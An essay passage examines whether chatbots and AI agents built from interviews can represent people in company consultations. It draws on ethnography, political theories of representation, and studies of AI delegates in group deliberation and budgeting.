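A text has polyphonic authority when several people speak in it on their own terms. Clifford's example is *Piman Shamanism*, whose title page lists an anthropologist, a shaman, an interpreter and an editor, three of them Papago Indians. They set out to give the shaman as much of the author's role as possible, including deciding what was important. Even so, the anthropologist started and organised the project.

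An interview-grounded chatbot can appear to have all four kinds of authority. Staff may feel that they have met a nurse. An answer that begins "nurses feel" presents nurses as a collective author. The chat looks like a dialogue, although the interviewee takes no part in it. A set of 200 personas looks polyphonic, but the company writes the question, chooses the model and adds up the replies.

Editing can also hide the people who helped produce a person's words. Clifford describes eight months of daily discussions about ritual among the anthropologist Victor Turner, a Ndembu healer called Muchona and a schoolteacher, Windson Kashinakaji. The teacher turned Muchona's technical terms and village slang into language Turner could follow. Turner then published an essay that made this three-way conversation into a portrait of Muchona.

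Longer quotations help only up to a point because, as Clifford put it, "Quotations are always staged by the quoter." An ethnographer who lets people speak at length still chooses the passages, their order and the commentary around them. *Writing Culture*, the 1986 essay collection edited by Clifford and Marcus, examines how ethnographers do this and therefore treats any portrayal of a people as open to challenge.

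In one of the essays, Renato Rosaldo discusses Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie's history of the medieval French village of Montaillou. The villagers' words survive because an inquisitor questioned them about heresy. Rosaldo objects that Le Roy Ladurie treated these records too much like fieldwork interviews, when the villagers were answering a man with the power to punish them.

Tony Free criticised this focus on writing, arguing that it had replaced the image of a scientist who sees everything with that of a writer who manipulates everything. His warning is fair, because choosing quotations is different from inventing them, and the villagers' testimony limited what Le Roy Ladurie could plausibly write. Transcripts constrain a chatbot less, because it can invent a sentence and present it in the same voice as the interviewees' own words.

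### An answer made for a listener

Charles Briggs gave the argument a more practical basis in *Learning How to Ask* (1986). As a young man he did fieldwork in Córdova, a Spanish-speaking community in New Mexico, where he learned very little from asking an elderly couple of wood carvers direct questions. He realized that young people there were supposed to learn by watching and listening, and that elders decided when to teach them. An interview gave Briggs control of the conversation, which local custom did not allow someone of his age.

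Briggs concluded that interviewer and respondent make an answer together. A respondent works out what kind of conversation this is, what the interviewer already knows and what the question is for, and shapes the answer to fit. A researcher who lifts the answer out and treats it as the respondent's opinion ignores how the encounter shaped it. Briggs wanted researchers to keep using interviews, but to learn first how people in a community ordinarily ask and tell each other things.

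His argument applies to the interviews AI companies conduct. The professionals Anthropic interviewed were talking about Claude to a version of Claude. Some may have been more polite than they would have been with a colleague, and others more frank because no person was listening, but a reader can't tell which from the transcripts alone.

A follow-up question can also change what an earlier answer means. Clifford retells a story from Raymond Firth, who worked on the Pacific island of Tikopia. Firth's friend Pa Fenuatara told a group that a spirit had softened his fishing nets and made them slimy. Firth asked whether this was traditional knowledge. "No, my own thought," said Fenuatara, and added with a laugh that it was his own piece of traditional knowledge. A chatbot with only the first part of this exchange could easily report that Tikopians believe spirits rot their nets. Firth avoided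 that mistake because he could ask Fenuatara.

Some scholars who think people make meaning together believe a machine can take part. In *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) argue that a chatbot can be an active partner in making meaning, whether or not it has any inner life. They analyse a 2023 conversation in which the journalist Kevin Roose repeatedly asked Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, what it felt and wished for. His questions prompted it to describe feelings and wishes.

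If Jones and colleagues are right, the company's staff have a real conversation with a nurse's chatbot when they question it. But the chatbot's answers are partly a response to the staff's questions, and the nurse took part in a different conversation some months earlier.

Some information does carry over from one conversation to another. Park and colleagues' simulations stayed almost as accurate when summaries replaced the interview transcripts, so facts about a person's work, health and family can evidently survive without the wording of the interview. But a consultation is also supposed to find out how firmly the person meant a remark and whether they would stand by it once somebody explained the consequences, and these probably depend more on the encounter.

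### Speaking for people and portraying them

In "Can the Subaltern Speak?" (1988), the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak distinguished two meanings of "represent." German uses *Vertretung* for acting on someone's behalf politically, as a delegate does, and *Darstellung* for portraying them, as a painter does. Spivak took the contrast from Karl Marx's account of French peasants who were too scattered to defend their interests as a class and so looked to a ruler to do it for them. "Subaltern" refers to people so far from power that institutions do not register what they say.

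Spivak criticised intellectuals, among them Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, who said that oppressed people could speak for themselves. She thought saying so let them overlook their own part in portraying those people. A chatbot that answers in the first person makes its builder's part even easier to overlook.

Her distinction shows why a company would be mistaken to assume that an accurate simulation of a nurse has the right to agree to anything on the nurse's behalf. The simulation is a portrait, however accurate it becomes, and a delegate's right to act for others does not come from resembling them. A union official, for example, may bargain for nurses without resembling any of them. What does give a delegate that right is a question for theories of political representation.

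In "The Problem of Speaking for Others" (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether people should speak for others at all. She begins with Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Indigenous women. A group of Indigenous writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed. Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how audiences understand and value what they hear, so a privileged person who speaks for a less privileged group can strengthen the hierarchy they hoped to weaken.

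Alcoff rejects the general rule that people should speak only for themselves. She argues that nobody can speak in a way that affects only themselves, because even a personal account shapes how listeners think about other people in the speaker's position. People who stay silent can also abandon those who need an ally with access to an audience, and she suspects that some decline to speak for others mainly to protect themselves from criticism. She prefers that people speak with and to others where they can. When they do speak for others, she asks them to examine their motive, consider how their own position affects what they say, remain accountable for it, and look at its actual effects.

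Alcoff's argument makes it harder to reject chatbots outright. The company will decide how its assistant treats teenagers whether or not it builds a chatbot from interviews, and its staff will rely on some assumptions about parents and nurses. A chatbot based on 200 interviews might well correct those assumptions. But the company can also write to the people themselves, and Alcoff's defence of speaking for others is weakest when those others are available and able to speak.

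### When people decline to answer

Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist, studied how people in her own community of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, argued about who belonged. In "On Ethnographic Refusal" (2007), she describes interviews in which people would not explain things they knew about. She did not press them, and she left some of what she knew out of her writing. She was wary of what outsiders might do with the material, because governments had long used accounts of Indigenous people to control them.

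Simpson treats interviewees' refusals to answer as findings rather than missing data. The refusals showed her where people thought an outsider's right to know ended, and she connects them with the community's claim to govern itself. An interviewee who says "I'd rather not go into that" is taking a position on what the interviewer is entitled to know.

A chatbot is likely to lose an informant's silences and refusals. Its builders can instruct it to decline certain questions, but then they, rather than the informant, decide what to withhold. A model may also fill a pause with a fluent answer. Søltoft and colleagues found that theirs replaced business owners' awkward silences about cybersecurity with correct terminology. A nurse who changed the subject when the interviewer mentioned her children may have done so deliberately. If so, a chatbot that infers her views on parenting from the rest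 of the transcript would override her choice without anyone noticing.

### Questions to ask of a chatbot

These arguments suggest four questions for anyone who wants to use a chatbot's answers as evidence of what people think:

1. Who selected the words? The answer may be the interviewee, an editor, a search program or the model itself.
2. To whom did the person say them, and for what purpose?
3. Can the person refuse, or answer back when the portrayal is wrong?
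4. Who answers for the portrayal if it misleads somebody or does harm?

The company's chatbot does badly on all of them. A search program and a model choose its words. The interviewees were talking to an AI interviewer about their own use of the assistant, and nobody had told them about the proposal on teenagers. They never see the chatbot's replies, so they can't correct them. If the chatbot gives a bad answer, the company can blame the model's developer, and the developer can blame the transcripts.

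The company could later improve some of these answers by showing interviewees what their chatbots say, letting them withdraw, and naming a staff member responsible for the system. But it could not change whom they were originally talking to, so for a new question it would have to ask them again.

### Ethnographies fail some of these tests too

The best reply to this case is that ethnographers' own books fail several of the tests, and people are right to value them anyway. Geertz heard Cohen's story more than fifty years after the event, from an informant he does not name. Geertz chose the passage, and by the time he published it the sheikh was dead and could not object. He called anthropological writings "fictions", in the sense that somebody makes them, but he still thought they could add to the "consultable record" of how people have lived.

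Geertz (1988), in *Works and Lives*, later defended the study of ethnography as a form of writing. He did not believe it would stop anthropologists from reporting how people live, though he expected it to damage some professional myths about how their books persuade readers. On this view, the fact that an author shaped a text is no reason to reject it. A defender of chatbots can make the same argument about a simulation shaped by its builder.

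The reply refutes the claim that words are worthless outside their original encounter. Clifford's own examples support it, because in both of them people's words became useful well after the conversation, for purposes the ethnographer had not foreseen. Malinowski printed many Trobriand spells that he admitted he did not understand, and later readers, including Trobrianders, could find things in them that he had missed. Rosaldo went to the Philippines to study social structure, but Ilongot people insisted on telling him local histories, and he grudgingly filled notebooks with them. Those stories eventually became the subject of his book.

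But these examples support keeping transcripts more than building chatbots. The spells stayed on the page for anyone to reread, while a chatbot produces new wording each time it answers. A retrieval program would also have done little to help Rosaldo, because his most valuable material answered a question he had not thought to ask.

An ethnography also does better on the fourth test. Its named author says "I" when describing their own actions and usually refers to the informants in the third person. But Clifford, drawing on the anthropologist Dan Sperber, argues that a phrase such as "the Nuer think" blends the ethnographer's view with those of informants, so that no identifiable person is speaking. A persona goes further by saying "I" for somebody who did not write the sentence. A builder could avoid this by having the system describe the interviews in the third person and quote them exactly,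 which would make it more like an ethnography and less like an interviewee.

Even the best ethnography is not a consultation. According to Clifford, E. E. Evans-Pritchard went to study the Nuer at the urgent request of the colonial government of Sudan, shortly after a punitive military expedition. He spent eleven months among people who were suspicious of him and skilfully evaded his questions. *The Nuer* (1940) still became a classic. A colonial official could have learned a great deal from it about how the Nuer organised their politics, but not whether they agreed to anything the government planned to do next.

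## The case that consultation gives people standing as well as gathering their views

A colonial official who had read *The Nuer* closely might have predicted correctly how the Nuer would react to a new tax. If he then imposed the tax without asking them, defenders of consultation would say he had wronged them, however good his prediction was. Their argument has four steps:

1. A decision that binds people should be answerable to them.
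2. A decision-maker answers to people only if they can authorise it to act, object to its plans and hold it to account afterwards.
3. A simulation can do none of these things for them, however accurate it is.
4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot make a simulation a substitute for consulting people.

More accurate simulations than Park and colleagues' would not weaken this argument, because it applies even to a perfectly accurate simulation. A critic has to show that some decisions don't require giving people an answer, that people can get an answer in other ways, or that a simulation can help them get one.

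### Whether a company's rule binds anyone

A government can fine or imprison people who break its rules, while a company that decides how its assistant talks to teenagers is only designing a product, which anyone who dislikes it can stop using. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept that democratic values matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the state's coercive power.

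But the rule about teenagers affects people who cannot easily avoid it. A mother may not know that her son uses the assistant, and a boy who confides in it will not have compared its policies with a competitor's. The company is somewhat accountable to them for what it decides, though less than a government would be. The argument for standing is therefore stronger for this rule than for a change to the assistant's greeting, for which the company is accountable to almost nobody. Staff could use a simulation to choose a greeting without wronging anyone.

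### Four views of representation

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, gives the standard account of what it takes to represent somebody. She defines representing, at its most basic, as making present again. She also distinguishes four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out. How well a persona based on an interview with a nurse represents that nurse differs greatly from one view to the next.

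Formalistic representation concerns the arrangements that give a representative the position. Its two parts are authorisation, such as an election, and accountability, such as the chance to vote the representative out. The nurse's persona has neither, because she agreed only to a research interview and cannot dismiss the program that speaks as her. Agent representatives are an attempt to supply both.

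On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people represented. This view offers the strongest case for personas, because accuracy scores measure resemblance. Pitkin objected that resemblance leaves "no room for representation as accountability". A persona built from a nurse's interview could match her answer to every question without being accountable to her.

People also care about some resemblances more than others. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) is a study of assemblies of ordinary people chosen to mirror the public. In its first survey, 1,151 people in the UK saw pairs of invented candidates and chose which would represent them better. A second survey had 576 participants. Shared politics mattered most. For an assembly on climate change, a shared level of concern about the climate mattered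 more than any demographic trait.

These results support using interviews rather than personas built from age, sex and region, because an interview may reveal a person's politics and concerns. However, the respondents were choosing between people who would sit in a room and argue, so their answers do not show that they would accept software with the right opinions. Kalayci and colleagues also found that panels balanced by demographics and party matched the spread of climate concern no better than random samples. A company could balance its 200 interviewees the same way and still have the wrong mix of views about parents and privacy.

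Symbolic representation depends on whether the people represented accept the representative, and nobody has asked the nurse whether she accepts her persona. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews the nearest evidence, a German experiment from 2020. Participants consistently regarded AI that made public decisions alone as illegitimate, but objected less when it supported human officials. The experiment was about AI making decisions, not portraying people, and it predates today's chatbots. Still, the nurse might plausibly accept her persona as an aid to the staff but reject it as a replacement for herself.

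Substantive representation means acting in people's interests while remaining responsive to them. Pitkin thought of the represented person as "capable of action and judgment", someone whose wishes might always become relevant even when the representative does not follow them. The persona only supplies an answer, which the staff then act on, perhaps to the nurse's benefit. But if she changes her mind next month, or objects to what they did in her name, they cannot find out from a persona made from last spring's transcript. The persona is still a portrait in Spivak's sense, and the staff still lack a delegate's authority.

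### Representatives whom nobody appointed

The claim that answering to people requires their authorisation is too strong, because people can have representatives they never chose. In the eighteenth century, Birmingham elected no members of Parliament. Edmund Burke held that the city was still "virtually" represented, because Bristol sent members who stood for the trading interest the two cities shared. Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation*, an online extract from Pitkin's book, connects this view with Burke's belief that most people were incapable of governing themselves.

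A defender of simulation can drop that belief and still hold that people can be represented by someone who shares their interests. But although Birmingham's traders had no member of Parliament of their own, they had some protection because Bristol's voters shared their interest and could remove a member who harmed it. Nobody who shares nurses' interests can remove the company's simulated nurses or the staff who consult them.

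The political scientist Jane Mansbridge gives a more persuasive reason to relax the requirement. She argues that punishing representatives often works badly, and that people may do better to choose someone who already shares their aims. Accountability then mainly means that representatives explain their decisions. In its fuller form, both sides question and answer each other and check whether they still agree. A company could do this without holding a vote, but it could not do it with personas, because no nurse hears the reasons that staff type into the nurse's chatbot.

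The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, for example by taking their statements as the group's own or inviting them to stand in for its members. Salkin does not count this as authorisation, and she notes that some of these representatives do not know they have the role. If the company's staff ask the chatbot what nurses think, they may be treating a nurse who described her own work last spring as a representative of her profession, without her knowledge.

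Salkin does allow outsiders to represent a group in some circumstances, such as when speaking up would put its members at risk of serious harm. A girl who is afraid of her father cannot safely join a public consultation on whether an assistant should tell girls to talk to their fathers, so someone else has to raise her case. A child-protection worker could do it, and a simulation based on earlier confidential interviews might help. The nurses and teachers are in no such danger, and the company knows how to reach them.

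These cases show that people do not have to authorise a representative in advance. But real people still need to hear the company's reasons and be able to object.

### What participants lose

Agnew and colleagues give the most detailed account of why a simulation cannot object on anyone's behalf. They reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants, starting with seven prominent ones and following citations to nine more. Thirteen were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products, in fields including psychology, marketing, survey research and AI development. The review included only works that tested or pursued replacement, not those that only discussed it. Agnew and colleagues judged ten of the proposals to be in favour of replacement, five mixed and one critical. They do not present the sample as exhaustive, and the way they selected it was likely to favour supporters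 of replacement.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), one of the 16, replaced some of the human feedback used to train a model with the model's own judgments. The developers valued being able to change the training objective without collecting new human labels.

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people with models damages three things. The first is representation, which they take to include responding as people's views change. They say models trained on human writing do this only weakly, because none of the proposals included a way to correct a model that no longer matched the people it represented.

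Agnew and colleagues use "inclusion" to mean that participants share power. When a model replaces participants, some of that power passes to the developer and some disappears. A participant who sees something unethical can go to a regulator or a newspaper, but Agnew and colleagues do not expect a model to do so.

Agnew and colleagues also think researchers lose understanding when chatbots replace people, because interpreting an answer involves imagining oneself in the other person's place. They give the example of an alien that appears in a laboratory and knocks the mouse, so that the computer records a "two" on a seven-point scale. The researcher has the same data as she would from a human participant but no grounds for calling it a preference. A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human text, but they think a researcher can still imagine herself in its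 place only to a very limited extent.

The argument about understanding is the weakest of the three. If researchers had checked a simulation's answers against those of real people, staff could rely on them without imagining what it is like to be the simulation, just as a nurse can rely on a thermometer. Staff could not rely in the same way on the reasons the simulation gave.

The argument about inclusion is stronger. A chatbot may well state the nurse's objection more clearly than she would, but it will not cancel her subscription or complain to her union if the staff ignore the objection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", and holds that affected people must be able to correct how a model portrays them and contest how much weight it gives their views. Low and colleagues similarly observe that developers bring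 in the people they simulate to provide training data, not to hold anyone to account.

Some people would gladly give up the role. Agnew and colleagues accept this and say that a truly inclusive process would ask them. If the nurse replies that the company may use her transcript and should stop emailing her, she has exercised her standing by declining to take part. The company cannot infer that reply from her silence or her persona.

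### Parts of democracy that matter apart from results

Lazar and Manuali help to explain why someone might object to losing a say even if the outcome stayed the same. Of the six democratic values they list, equality, authorisation and participation have value in themselves. The other three are valuable for what they bring about. Conciliation lets people with opposing interests live together peacefully, transformation changes people's minds through meeting one another, and collective intelligence pools what people know to reach better decisions.

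Equality here means equal standing. Some people will always have more influence than others, but giving everyone an equal right to contribute affirms that nobody's claim counts for less. Authorisation gives people control over those who act for them. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, participation is part of a good life. A citizen cannot develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine.

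Not all of this applies to a company's consultation. Answering an email about an AI assistant is a very modest exercise of civic virtue, and the company makes the final decision whatever people tell it. The points about equality and authorisation apply better, but only in a weaker form. Someone genuinely invited to object has at least some influence over the company, which she lacks if staff consult a simulation of her instead.

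Lazar and Manuali considered models that would predict a voter's judgments and stand in for them. Setting aside whether such models work, they concede that elected politicians often represent people badly and that a model might follow a person's preferences more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running. But they object that such a model treats preferences as fixed, whereas people who meet their opponents may revise their views, and the losing side may find it easier to accept the result. In their conclusion they call AI political representatives a bad idea "on first principles". Even *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which describes training such models, does not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

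They view summaries more favourably. A government that uses a language model to summarise thousands of consultation replies may strengthen participation, provided the summary is faithful. They worry that models pick out common points and miss the few people who say that a policy would seriously harm them. But those people have at least replied, and they can point to what they wrote.

### An experiment in losing

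Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's acceptance of a decision that went against them. If democratic procedures help to produce this consent, researchers should be able to observe the effect. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing other people's experiences increases losers' consent.

The participants were 181 people in the United States with at least a year's work experience, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. They all voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. About a week earlier, 90 of them had spoken to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and views.

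After voting, 86 participants explored a display that showed each interviewee as an avatar, placed by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear clips of each person's own voice. The remaining 95 went straight to the result. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

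The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34 and the sense that one's own input mattered by 0.29, but the evidence for these two effects was weaker (p = 0.06 for each). Participants' support for the policies did not measurably change, so they had apparently come to trust a decision they still disagreed with.

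Those figures are for people who had not been interviewed. Among those who had, the display's estimated effect on trust was 0.53 lower, leaving a gain of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The estimate is imprecise, but it should worry a company whose 200 contacts have all given interviews. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, which may also have raised their expectations.

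Some participants cared that the voices were real. One suspected that the vote percentages were invented until a clip from their own interview appeared among the profiles. Another, who saw no profiles, wondered whether the other voters existed, given how good AI had become. No group heard simulated people, so the experiment cannot show whether simulated voices would have the same effect. It also cannot separate the effect of the voices from that of the chart or the background stories.

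The design also creates a problem for defenders of consultation. The decisions were invented, and the researchers chose the profiles so that the visible support would match a predetermined result. Participants came to trust a process in which their votes had no effect. A company could perhaps win its customers' trust in the same way. The case for standing therefore has to depend on whether people could have changed anything, and not only on how fairly they feel they were treated.

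### Consultation without power

Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), showed how often they could not. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She defined participation as the redistribution of power to people who lack it, and arranged what officials called "participation" on eight rungs:

| Rung, from the top | Arnstein's grouping |
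|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Citizen power |
| Placation, consultation, informing | Tokenism |
| Therapy, manipulation | Non-participation |

Consultation is only the fourth rung from the bottom of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Arnstein thought it could be a legitimate step, but when officials offer nothing else, people have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. She acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification and that describing real programmes might take 150 rungs.

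At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, an official told 300 residents that their presence was an example of "participation in planning", although residents had not helped to write the proposal. He then asked them to raise their hands if they favoured each item, such as a health clinic, and an observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood.

Surveys could also mislead when people didn't know their options. Poor mothers repeatedly told researchers that they most wanted small playgrounds for young children. Arnstein says most of them answered without knowing what else was possible, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was an option. A simulation that matched every mother's answer would also have recommended playgrounds. The mothers needed to learn what was possible and have a chance to answer again.

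Consultation went better in Denver, where planners had assumed that residents needed lessons in shopping because local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that these storekeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents had no formal power, but they could reject the planners' diagnosis, and the planners were still willing to change it.

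People may also speak differently when they believe that something depends on their answer. In an urban planning experiment, *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) found mostly positive comments on a project in a fictitious city. In newspaper comment sections, residents of Lausanne had reacted very differently to the real project that inspired it. Those sections attract angry people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving people standing can improve the information they provide. A chatbot built from the company's transcripts may miss objections that its interviewees would raise to a real proposal.

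### A bad consultation or a good simulation

Arnstein's examples give defenders of simulation their best reply. Suppose a company settles its rule on teenagers, then holds a meeting about it and changes nothing. Parents and teenagers would be better off with a competitor that consulted nobody but rewrote its rule because a simulation correctly predicted that most parents would want the assistant to ask first whether home is safe.

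Defenders of consultation should concede that sham meetings do not give people standing, and that those who hold them have no grounds for looking down on a company whose simulation got the answer right. If an emergency left no time to ask anyone, using the simulation would be better than guessing. But this compares the worst kind of consultation with the best kind of simulation, and a company that can reach its 200 interviewees can consult them properly.

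The competitor's good conduct also depends entirely on its staff, who could run the simulation several times and keep the answer they liked without any parent knowing. Easy access to personas may also weaken the habit of asking people. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which tested personas as a way to bring missing perspectives into group discussions, warns that organisations may come to rely on them instead of recruiting people with different views.

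People who attend a sham meeting, by contrast, know what they said and can see that it changed nothing. In New Haven, after that meeting and many like it, residents demanded control of the programme.

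## The case for agents that people authorise and can correct

Defenders of agent representatives start from the fact that most people affected by a decision never attend the meeting about it, even when the meeting is well run. They can accept that a persona built from old transcripts gives nobody standing and still think an AI agent could give some standing to people who would otherwise have none. The agent would interview a person, speak for her in a discussion she has no time to attend, and then show her what it said so she could correct it.

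In the company's case, the nurse might spend ten minutes telling an agent what she thinks about teenagers and their parents. The agent would then argue for her views in a discussion with agents for the other 199 people. It would be her delegate because she appointed it and can overrule or dismiss it. A persona built from last spring's transcript would not be her delegate, even if it said the same things.

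In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys put most weight on the power to correct an agent. They want agents used for decisions that leave people out because bringing everyone together costs too much, not as replacements for people who are already taking part.

Anthis and colleagues add that agents could take part in technical discussions that people would need training to join, and in discussions that depend on private information. For instance, the company might let agents read its records of conversations with distressed teenagers, which it could never show to 200 members of the public. But if the nurse's agent changes its position because of something it isn't allowed to tell her, she cannot judge whether it had a good reason, and her power to correct it is much less useful.

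### The same outcome with or without the person

What would make such an agent a good representative? Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a formal answer in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Let π* stand for how the members of a group would behave if they all took part in person, and π′ for how the group behaves when agents replace one or more of them. A decision procedure, τ, turns what everyone says into an outcome, ω. The function g(ω) lists how much each member benefits from that outcome. In simplified notation, the agents represent their people well if

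E[g(ω) | π′, τ] = E[g(ω) | π*, τ]

for every procedure τ under consideration, where E is the average over many runs. In words, each member should do as well from the group's decision, on average, as if the people had spoken for themselves. To score an agent, Jarrett and colleagues take the largest gap between the two sides, so a perfect agent scores zero.

By this standard, an agent's wording can differ from the person's, for example by being more polite or having more spelling mistakes, as long as the difference does not affect the decision. But an agent whose remarks are each nearly right may still fail, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

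An agent can also pass despite misrepresenting the person's view. Suppose the company adopts whatever most of the 200 people want, and 120 favour urging the teenager to tell a parent while 80 are against. The nurse is against, but her agent mistakenly votes in favour. The count becomes 121 to 79, the company adopts the same rule, and the agent passes. The definition guards against this only if the procedures considered include one in which her answer would have mattered, such as requiring the company to reply to every objection.

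If an agent is judged by whether it gets the same outcome the person would have got alone, a very persuasive agent would fail, because it would win things the person could not have. Many people might prefer that agent, just as they would prefer a lawyer who argues better than they do. Matching the outcome is therefore a reasonable standard for predicting what a group would decide, but a questionable one for judging an advocate.

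Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 online sessions in which groups of three to five people in the UK discussed a political question. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms. The models could read the person's opinion on the question and their writing on other questions, which helped much more than demographic facts did.

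When trained agents replaced some or all of the participants, the final statements were about as acceptable to the group as the originals. Untrained agents did significantly worse. However, a model estimated how acceptable the statements were, and no participants judged them. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person changed little whichever agent took over. In one session, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained agent made the same point, while a smaller one just approved of the draft. With this mediator, both responses might lead to much the same statement.

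Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling any agent a representative. Their agents also had an easier task than the nurse's agent would, because each person they represented had already given an opinion on the question.

### Three ways to divide a budget

Anthis and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, asked people what they thought of being represented. They had 746 Americans take part in dividing budgets for AI safety. On the topic of privacy, for example, participants had to split 100% of the money among requiring consent for the use of personal data, restricting government surveillance, using less personal data, and giving people control of their data and payment for it. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

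- In "direct discussion", the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents playing invented people. An AI "Policy Writer" revised a draft budget after each of three rounds.
- In the agent process, an agent asked the participant three questions and then took their place in a similar chat.
- In the single-AI process, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant itself, read mock interviews with four invented people, and worked out a budget alone.

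At the end, participants rated their satisfaction out of 10. The average was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent process and 6.1 for the single AI.

The study's headline figure is that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Participants rated their satisfaction in a questionnaire after each process, with items such as whether the process was "pleasant to use". The agent process scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26/0.38 = 68%). The share differs on the study's other measures. In the table, the first three shares are calculated from the published effects, and Anthis and colleagues report the 82%.

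| Measure | Agent process above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings while each process was running | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The share was about 58% in the comparison at the end, which is probably the best guide to people's preferences because by then they had tried all three processes. The difference between agents and direct discussion on fairness was small enough to be due to chance.

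All of these percentages treat direct discussion as 100%, but the participant was the only human in that chat, and nobody in the study discussed a budget with another person. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with an imagined discussion among humans, opinion split about evenly. The study therefore shows that people prefer being represented to having one AI decide alone, but it can't show how much of a real consultation's value agents preserve.

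Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, but these judgments explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. This suggests that people want more than accuracy from a process, and it fits the argument that they also value having a part in the decision. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", although others found it hard to keep up with the chatbots when speaking for themselves.

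People represented by agents still reconsidered their preferences. Their own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points during the agent process, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. Lazar and Manuali's worry that AI representatives treat preferences as fixed may therefore be less serious when people can follow the debate. But Anthis and colleagues did not measure how much people's answers would have shifted without discussion, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency.

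### Satisfied with a worse agent

Satisfaction is also a poor measure of how well an agent serves someone. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in December 2025, for less than ten minutes each. Agents then bought and sold the employees' belongings without consulting them again. In two of four parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave each person an even chance of being represented by a less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

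When both models sold the same item, Opus got $3.64 more for it on average, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees did not notice, and rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the overall result Haiku got them.

People can at least compare prices afterwards. Someone whose agent argued for her in a policy discussion has no equivalent figure, so she may find it even harder to tell whether another agent would have done better. Anthis and colleagues' design would not help her find out, because participants used each process on a different topic. Nobody can therefore check whether an agent obtained the budget that the same person would have obtained by speaking, as Jarrett and colleagues' standard requires.

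One agent in Project Deal bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but he could have stopped the purchase if it had asked him first.

### One agent each, but unequal influence

Giving everyone an agent does not give everyone an equal say. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions, each among five agents representing invented people. They randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted. Identical budgets score 100, and the score falls by one for each percentage point of the money that goes to a different priority. If someone wants 40% for consent and 20% for limits on surveillance, and the group gives each 30%, the score is 90.

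People got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact percentages. Agents had more influence if they spoke later in each round or ran on Claude Opus 5. Those running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling an agent to be more or less analytical made no significant difference.

A second set of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows roughly how large these effects are. The final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes when their agent took part than when a group without it discussed the same topic. Each extra 10 words per message added 0.36 points. At that rate, going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent in the discussion. Going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1 points, and speaking fifth instead of first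 added 1.75.

If the company gave each of its 200 interviewees an agent, a nurse who asked hers to be considerate could lose ground to a parent who told his to push hard, and they might not realise why. Anyone who noticed this effect could exploit it. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating agents to influence the process.

The effect may depend on the task. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for what sellers had asked for in their interviews. This may be because a buyer can walk away from a pushy seller, whereas the Policy Writer had to produce a budget reflecting whatever the agents said.

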